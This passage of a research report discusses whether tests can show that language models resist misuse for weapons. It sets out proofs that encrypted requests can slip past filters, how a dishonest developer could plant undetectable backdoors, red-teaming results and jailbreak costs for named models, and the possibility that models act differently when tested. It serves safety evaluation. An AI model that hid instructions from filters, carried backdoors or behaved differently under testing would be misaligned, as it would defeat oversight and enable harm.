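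The standard puzzle starts with a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. For example, let n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who knows only these numbers squares 2 ten times, taking the remainder each time, and gets 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. The ten squarings produce 2^1024, and subtracting multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent doesn't change the remainder. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the shortcut from n alone.

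In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The attacker then takes a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing randomly between suitable words, and uses the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random choices. Because both look random, the resulting prompts look just like innocent ones. The model recovers the hidden message, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell these prompts from innocent ones.

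Ball and colleagues also prove that, for any model, there is another model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In that proof, whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden inside it. By contrast, an expert can read a list of laboratory steps and judge whether they would work.

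The researchers admit that the model in their main proof is contrived, since they designed it to find and obey hidden messages. They defend it by citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a weakness that had once seemed purely theoretical. The attack is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it is not evidence that ordinary models decode hidden messages. The researchers also conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety, but their proof shows only that no filter is adequate for every model.

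A developer therefore cannot certify a fast filter once and assume that it will protect every model. The main theorem would not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but such a filter would be expensive to run. The developer would also have to show that the filter was trustworthy.

### Backdoors that an auditor cannot find

Many proposals rely on outside auditors in case a developer is careless or dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show that a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor, a secret way to change a model's output. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company then sells the bank's customers a small change to their applications, perhaps to the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval.

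Their first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that checks the input for a hidden valid signature and changes the decision if there is one. An auditor who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test can do this.

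An auditor who can read the weights would notice that component. The second method therefore hides the backdoor in the random numbers used for training, so that even someone with the weights and the training data cannot detect it. The proof covers two simple types of classifier and assumes that certain mathematical problems, including one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), have no efficient solution. The work described here does not extend this second proof to large language models, but the proof shows that access to the weights is not always enough to detect a backdoor.

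Undetectable backdoors also affect the proofs of robustness that neural network verifiers produce. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a robust classifier can have a backdoored version in which every input has a small change that alters the answer, although no efficient test can distinguish the two. A sound verifier must never certify the backdoored version as robust. If the verifier is also efficient, it must nearly always refuse to certify the robust classifier too, because otherwise its results would distinguish the two.

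The auditor could supervise the training instead of inspecting the finished model. The developer would have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose, such as numbers from the auditor. Producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone, and the method does not work well when the developer also designs the training procedure. Adding random noise to inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the auditor knows roughly how large the secret change is. Training the model a little more does not reliably remove a backdoor, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

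### How far the theorems reach

Ball et al. and Goldwasser et al. prove that certain checks cannot catch every harmful model. However, a developer seeking approval needs only one safe model and one check that works on it. Someone who wants help with a weapon chooses the prompts but not the model. If the developer is honest, the results on long prompts and combined answers are therefore more relevant than those on puzzles and backdoors. Backdoors matter much more if the regulator doubts the developer's honesty.

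Großmann agrees that worst-case theorems do not rule out success with restricted systems. He argues that the theorems are still the right standard for a general guarantee, which has to hold in rare and difficult cases. His argument is persuasive for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for those cases. A typical-case guarantee may be enough for accidents, if the system's users resemble the people in the tests.

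A developer can avoid some of the theorems by releasing a more restricted system. Linux does something similar with eBPF, a way to add small programs to the operating system's core. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this effect on very simple models of programs. A basic rule that never admitted an unsafe model accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a list of approved answers, which Glukhov and colleagues say would make the model much less useful.

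Removing dangerous knowledge would avoid the problem of long prompts, because no part of the model could then give the instructions. But it would also make the model worse at legitimate biology, and the developer would still have to show that nothing useful to an attacker remained.

If a chatbot refuses every question about a subject such as microbiology, it is harder to piece together a method for growing anthrax from its answers. But vaccine engineers and students lose a useful tool, and the theorem on rare behaviour still applies if the developer relies on training alone to make the model refuse.

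The developer could instead accept a small stated risk. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) shows why a demand for perfect safety is much harder to meet. Its proof turns a logical formula with m true-or-false variables into an AI system that is safe on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if all 2^m inputs make the formula true, and nobody knows a fast method that can check this for every formula. But the proof applies only when the tolerated failure rate is below 1 in 2^m, which means that even one unsafe input would exceed it.

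With 20 variables, there are about a million possible inputs. If the regulator tolerated failures on 1 in 1,000 of them, about 3,000 random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the system met that limit. Like random test prompts, though, these tests would be weak evidence about inputs that an attacker picks. Großmann adds that rare failures accumulate when many people use a system. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a service that received a million such requests a day would fail on about ten of them.

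## Testing whether a model refuses

The most direct way to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests is to send it many of them and count the harmful answers. What the tester can conclude from the count depends on how many requests they sent, where the requests came from, and how reliably the judge identified harmful answers.

### What a perfect score allows

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of dangerous requests. If a tester draws n requests at random, independently of each other, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. To find out how high p could plausibly be after a perfect score, the tester looks for the value at which a perfect score would have had only a 5% chance:

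(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 10,000 tests and no failures, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If the public then sent the model a million dangerous requests of the same kind, up to 300 could get a harmful answer. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot show that. To show a rate below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million requests without a failure. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million requests.

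A tester may start with no idea of a model's failure rate and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that tester should conclude that the next 10,000 have only about a 50% chance of also producing none.

The formula also requires the tests to be independent. If a tester writes 100 basic requests and words each in 100 ways, the wordings of one request may tend to succeed or fail together. The 10,000 prompts could then provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, which would put the limit at about 3%.

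Engineers ran into this problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft computers that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 of them at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure.

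They also looked at the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it turns up and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The same year, Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the makers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that it met its numerical targets.

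Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli recognised that software could be testable if it receives inputs rarely in use and a tester can supply them much faster. By their figures, a system that handles one input a month might need only 16 days of testing. A large developer could probably run three million prompts. However, Butler and Finelli pointed out that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

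If a developer retrains a model after it fails a test, the earlier passed tests were tests of a different model. If the retraining used the prompts the model failed on, those prompts no longer show how it handles unfamiliar ones. Strictly, the developer should restart the count of passed tests from zero, with new prompts.

### Why attackers break the calculation

The 3/n limit assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. This assumption is less reasonable for a model than for an aircraft, because attackers search for prompts the model won't refuse, whereas wind conditions don't depend on bugs in the flight computer.

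Suppose that one in every 10 million prompts of a certain kind gets a harmful answer. A tester who tries 3 million at random will most likely find nothing, and can correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. An attacker who finds one of the rare prompts can send it repeatedly or post it online, and anyone who copies it may get a harmful answer almost every time. The attacker's success depends on how hard the prompt is to find, which the tester's failure rate does not measure.

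A developer can improve the test by using prompts that attackers have tried instead of relying on prompts that its own staff invented. However, attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. The test also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

### Errors by the harm judge

A refusal test counts only the failures that the harm judge recognises. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the share of tests that it flags is:

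flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If a judge that catches 70% of harmful answers flags nothing in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(0.7 × 10,000), or about 4.3 in 10,000, instead of the 3 in 10,000 for a judge that catches them all. A 70% catch rate is realistic. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited programs that label answers as harmful or harmless, and five of them caught between 65% and 76% of the harmful answers in a standard test set.

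The correction works only if the judge's misses are spread evenly. If the judge always misses one kind of harmful answer, running more tests won't reveal it, even 3 million of them. This can happen when a developer uses similar programs as the filter and the judge. The judge is then likely to accept the harmful answers that get past the filter, so the test can show almost no failures however many there are.

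False alarms also matter when the target failure rate is very low. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a test with 3 million prompts will produce about 3,000 false alarms. People would have to read them all to confirm that none is a real failure, and only experts could do this for answers about microbiology.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Counting failures leaves out how close each refusal came to being a harmful answer. Several researchers have tried to use this closeness to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to measure.

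*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on very small models with one, two or four layers. The methods estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token on random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. To establish the true frequencies, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They then picked tokens that ranked first between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no cases.

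One type of method, importance sampling, chooses prompts that are likely to produce the token. It then gives each success less weight to compensate, much as Angell and colleagues did with answers from an unsafe model.

The other type records the numbers inside the model as it processes ordinary prompts, then calculates how often similar numbers would produce the rare token. It works even if none of those prompts produces the token. The better version splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

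Both types did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling is useless if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled number. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers. With a reliable method of the second type, a developer could in principle discover a danger that no red-teamer had managed to trigger.

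Two years later, researchers were still working with small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for instance, could be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. Parulekar and Liu also noted that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

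Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Their own method often did better when both were equally bad. When underestimates were much worse, the method that recombines records could do better because it tends to overestimate. Methods that search for triggering prompts often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events, which is a dangerous error when deciding whether to release a model.

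All these experiments concern a single token after a random string, which is very different from a page of laboratory instructions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested commercial Claude models with requests for dangerous information. They chose 19 chemical and biological substances and used another model to write 100,000 requests about each. They then measured each request's chance of producing a particular harmful sentence or a key word from that sentence.

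The method uses the riskiest requests in a small set to predict how likely the riskiest request in a large set is to succeed. It relies on a pattern in the extreme values of many random quantities. If the highest chance of success is 10^−k, then k tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in 10^8 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10^6. This tenfold increase in requests cuts the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, the exponent falls to 4.5 and then to about 3.4, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should succeed about once in 2,400 tries. Yet a tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

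Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest chance of success among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the observed value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method fitted a standard curve to all the data instead of just the extremes, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The better method's average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have been far off.

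In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and counted those that contained the key word. They correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of its attempts 75% of the time. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, though the presence of a key word is a crude measure of harm.

Forecasts like these could stop a developer from treating a clean test as proof of safety. But a third of them were too low, so a regulator would want a wide margin. They also depend on later requests coming from the same source as the tested ones and on attackers not adapting. The researchers suggest running the forecast continuously on a live service. This could give early warning of a failure, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

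### Paying people to break the filters

Red-teaming directly tests a model against attackers who adapt, because testers are paid to keep changing their approach until something works. It measures how much effort a jailbreak takes.

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind on the filters introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and the developers use them to train one filter for prompts and another for answers. The answer filter reassesses the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

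Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 took an active part. It gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row. An attacker who already knows most of the steps might need only one or two answers, so this focus leaves out part of the risk.

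To judge the results, the researchers first got answers to the same questions from a model without safeguards. They used a language model to list the key points in those answers and count how many each submitted answer contained. An answer passed if its score was at least half the average for the model without safeguards.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five.

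These scores depend heavily on the harm judge. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. The judge also did not reliably distinguish general knowledge from practical instructions, so it may have missed some harmful answers.

One report did appear to pass on all ten questions. The researchers traced this to a mistake in the software around the filters and did not count the report. Excluding it is fair when evaluating the filters, but a real attacker would still have got the answers. A developer making a claim about the whole service has to count every failure, whatever caused it.

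The bigger problem was that this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters. But the participants had attacked only the earlier version, so the evidence that people could not break the filters came from a different system than the evidence that the filters were practical for customers.

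### A cheaper successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of four systems with eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to reach that level of detail on all eight.

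| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in these tests | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads the prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
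| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version first checks the guarded model's internal activations, which takes very little compute. It then sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate filter and combines the two scores. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking this version and found one high-risk weakness, which took them 30 hours.

The older design shows that a clean red-teaming result may not hold for a related system. The filters that resisted thousands of hours of attack in 2025 had the same basic design, but they refused nearly half of all ordinary traffic. When Anthropic tested a version that refused less than 0.1%, red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours each.

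Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in the third system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore reflected the participants' skill and resources. A regulator who received only that result would have wrongly concluded that the system had no universal jailbreaks.

The single weakness found in the final version is encouraging but weak evidence that this version is harder to break. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 weaknesses on average. If the attempts were independent, there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence on cost and refusals is much stronger. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic and includes any refusals of dangerous requests. Chemists and biologists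 are probably refused more often than other users, since Sharma and colleagues had found that unnecessary refusals were more common on chemistry questions.

Combining two checks works best when they make different mistakes. If each of two filters misses one attack in 1,000, together they miss one in a million only if their misses are unrelated. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the internal check and a separate filter were less similar than those of two separate filters. This explains why the combination did well on known jailbreaks, but it cannot show that the misses are unrelated. Butler and Finelli had considered a similar idea for aircraft, in which several teams write the same program separately, and concluded that no feasible experiment could show that the programs fail together so rarely. Attackers also look for prompts that get past both checks, which makes shared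 misses more likely.

A jailbroken model may also give worse help than an unrestricted model would. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. This difference suggests that an attacker who keeps trying may find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

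Anthropic was testing its own product, whereas the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers systems from several companies. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, but it also found that experts took longer and longer to discover them for certain models and types of request. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

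In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a developer's success in one area may be weak evidence of success in another. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies attributed the progress to the engineering work that companies had put into their safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model will refuse at least as well as the old one.

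The cost of jailbreaking a model differs widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and costs across the four models varied more than a hundredfold.

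A regulator could base a requirement on figures like these. For example, a named team might have to fail to find a universal jailbreak within 500 hours or a budget of $100,000. Developers could meet such a requirement, and it would distinguish careful companies from careless ones. It would not prove that a model refuses every prompt that seeks dangerous help, and the institute's results suggest that no developer could honestly claim that about a model in 2025.

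An attacker who pays for a jailbreak can share it with others, who can use it for free until the developer notices and blocks it. A group that can pay for a laboratory can probably also afford a $14,000 jailbreak.

### Why the results do not apply to open weights

Everything Anthropic learned about its filters concerns a service that the company runs itself. People who download open weights can leave the filters out.

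Sharma and colleagues' results give some idea of how much protection would disappear. They took a sample of the prompts that red-teamers had used and sent them to different versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding a filter for prompts brought it down to 2%, and adding a filter for answers brought it to 0.5%. With these prompts, nearly all the protection came from the parts that a downloader can leave out. (The prompts came from people who were trying to defeat the safeguards, so refusal training would look better with ordinary dangerous requests.)

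Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusal training with further training. If a developer sends the model 3 million dangerous requests and it refuses them all, the 3/n limit on its failure rate applies only to the weights the developer tested, not to versions that people make from them later.

Attackers who run their own copy of a model can also make as many attempts as their computers allow, and no company sees their prompts or closes their accounts. In Davies's comparison, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

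The developer of a hosted service can also respond to new attacks. When Anthropic's red-teamers found weaknesses in the older filters, the company could build new ones and put them in front of the same model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, or stolen those of a hosted model, the developer cannot update their copies or take them back.

Before publishing weights, a developer would therefore have to assume that attackers will remove the refusals. It could retrain a copy of the model until the copy answers dangerous requests, then test how good the answers are. If the answers would help someone make a weapon, the original model's refusals are not evidence that releasing the weights is safe.

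## Testing whether a model gives real help with weapons

A developer who cannot show that a model will always refuse may still be able to show that its answers would not help anyone build a weapon. Testers check this by switching off the model's safeguards, or using a version that never had them, and measuring what people can do with the answers.

### Questions, plans and laboratory work

Written questions are the cheapest source of evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of the test, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%.

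Tests like this used to reassure developers, because a model that scored below expert virologists was unlikely to bring a beginner up to their level. Models now outscore the experts, so the results no longer give that reassurance. They also don't show that a model is dangerous, because the test doesn't measure what a beginner could do in a laboratory with the model's help. Novices who took the test with help from language models scored 28%, about half of what recent models scored on their own. The comparison is rough, since the novices may have used older models, but it suggests that users miss much of the information a model could give them.

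Newer tests cover more of the work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets tasks that require software tools as well as biology, and leading models match or exceed human experts on them. Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects, up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked for the next step. The best two agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the scientists' decisions. The test had only 20 tasks, and each agent tried each one once.

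A more expensive method is to have people write a plan for an attack, some with the model and some without, and have experts grade the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it reviewed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

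Amazon has since run a much larger study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) analysed plans from 527 participants for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some participants planned with a pre-release model from the start, some had only ordinary internet search, and some planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones involved the model.

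The experts judged that the model's instruction reached expert level in 19% of the biology cases. Even so, only the radiological plans improved enough to count as what Gupta and colleagues call material uplift; the biology plans did not. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Nobody carried out these plans, so the graders had to estimate whether they would work. The graders also couldn't tell from a plan whether its author had the skill to follow it. That skill can only be tested in a laboratory, and even there, as Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Researchers have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills, and then argue that success at them is some evidence of the ability to build a bioweapon.

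### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The non-profit Active Site and its partners report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

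The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose any of the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but their only training was in safety and how to use language models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

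Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure of success as completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, the language-model group would do at least this well in about 76% of such trials.

The language-model group did better on other measures. In one core task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and those with access to the models thought less of them as the weeks went on.

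Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks. It estimates that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a "typical" task by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that language models help at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32. Hong and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the registered result, but it makes much better use of the partial successes.

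### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The trial found no significant difference, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from this that language models give no uplift. The trial's numbers can be used to estimate how large that error could be.

difference = 4/77 − 5/76 = −1.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 3.8 points

The usual 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from about −9 to +6 points. That formula is unreliable when successes are rare. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable with small counts, gives about −10 to +7 points.

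The result is therefore compatible with language models doubling a beginner's chance of success, from 6.6% to about 13%, or considerably reducing it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that with groups of this size, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes among the 77 would have put the language-model group ahead.

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks, and 150 participants would have been plenty to detect a gap of that size. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding with the internet alone, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and would have missed a tripling about a quarter of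 the time.

An ordinary trial assumes that the model makes no difference unless the data show otherwise. Small or badly run trials seldom detect a difference, so the worst trials produce the most reassuring results. Akash complained about this problem in 2023, when testers treated a model as safe because they had found nothing.

Equivalence testing reverses the assumption. Somebody first chooses a margin M, the largest acceptable uplift. The test then assumes that the true uplift is at least M, and the developer has to produce data that contradict this. The developer passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the uplift is below M. A small trial has a wide interval and will usually fail, so the developer has a reason to run a big one. A full equivalence test also checks that the effect is not too far below zero, but a regulator would need only the one-sided version, which drug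 researchers call a non-inferiority test.

The one-sided 95% upper limit in Hong and colleagues' trial is about 5.4 points, so the result would pass with a margin of 10 points and narrowly fail with a margin of 5.

If both groups really have the same success rate p, the number of people needed in each group for a 90% chance of passing is roughly:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / M²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 1.282 to a 90% chance of passing. The table uses p = 6%, close to the value observed in the trial.

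| Largest acceptable uplift | Participants needed in total | Would the 2025 trial have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 190 | Yes |
| 5 points | about 770 | No |
| 2 points | about 4,800 | No |
| 1 point | about 19,000 | No |
| 0.1 points | about 1.9 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 19 billion | No |

The last row uses the illustrative limit for biological weapons in *Affirmative safety*. A test at that limit would need more than twice as many participants as there are people in the world. All the rows assume the favourable case, in which the model gives no real uplift. If the model gives a real uplift of half the margin, the developer needs about four times as many participants.

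A regulator would have to decide which row is good enough. If 100 people a year seriously tried to make a weapon, and the trial's tasks were as hard as the real work, a margin of one percentage point would allow one extra success a year, which nobody would accept for a weapon that could start a pandemic. In reality, an attacker would succeed much less often than someone in the trial, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and left out several stages of the work. But to allow for this, the regulator would need to estimate how much harder the real work is, which the trial doesn't measure.

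Money and time also limit these trials. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's co-authors says it cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with a one-point margin would cost about $240 million, more than the £100 million that the British government is putting into its new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Larger trials would probably be cheaper per person, but they would take longer, and companies launched four new frontier models while this trial was running. The co-author suggests running trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. He adds that this works only when a developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which excludes models with open weights.

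Amazon did set a margin in advance, at 10% of each grading scale, but used it to test for uplift rather than to rule uplift out. To count as material uplift, an improvement had to reach 10% of the scale, be statistically significant, and show up both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. An improvement of 12% that narrowly missed significance would have counted as no material uplift. In the chemical plans, the model improved some revisions, but this didn't count because it hadn't also improved the plans written from scratch. An equivalence test with the same margin would have required Amazon to show that improvements of 10% or more were unlikely. Gupta and colleagues' result for biology may well pass such a test, but finding no material uplift under Amazon's rule is a different claim from showing that an improvement of 10% or more is unlikely.

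The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a planning trial that compared the company's new model, Beam, with an existing one called Kimi K3. The trial had 20 participants, including one significant outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection acknowledges this but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A trial of 20 people cannot establish that, and comparing two models can show only whether one helps more than the other, so both could be very helpful.

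### Whether newer models would do better

As of October 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have reported results. Reflection says its own trials are at an early stage. The best evidence about newer models comes from a re-examination of the 2025 trial.

Researchers at RAND and SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the virology test, read the participants' conversations with the models and their lab notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans explain in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that one task began with choosing which of the supplied materials to use, a decision participants could make entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the language-model group appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

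But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the practical work with choices that could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, almost double the 21% from the original count of 56. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

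The 41% is probably too high a forecast for everyone else, since the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it weakens the explanation that beginners fail because nobody can learn laboratory skills from text. In a related essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a protection. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, models that give better advice could produce more uplift even if their users were no more skilled. Measuring how much more would require running the trial again.

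Another limitation of Hong and colleagues' trial is that its comparison group had no language models, so the trial measured what language models as a whole add to internet access. A developer about to release one more model usually wants to know what it adds to the models people already have, an effect that will be smaller and harder to measure.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

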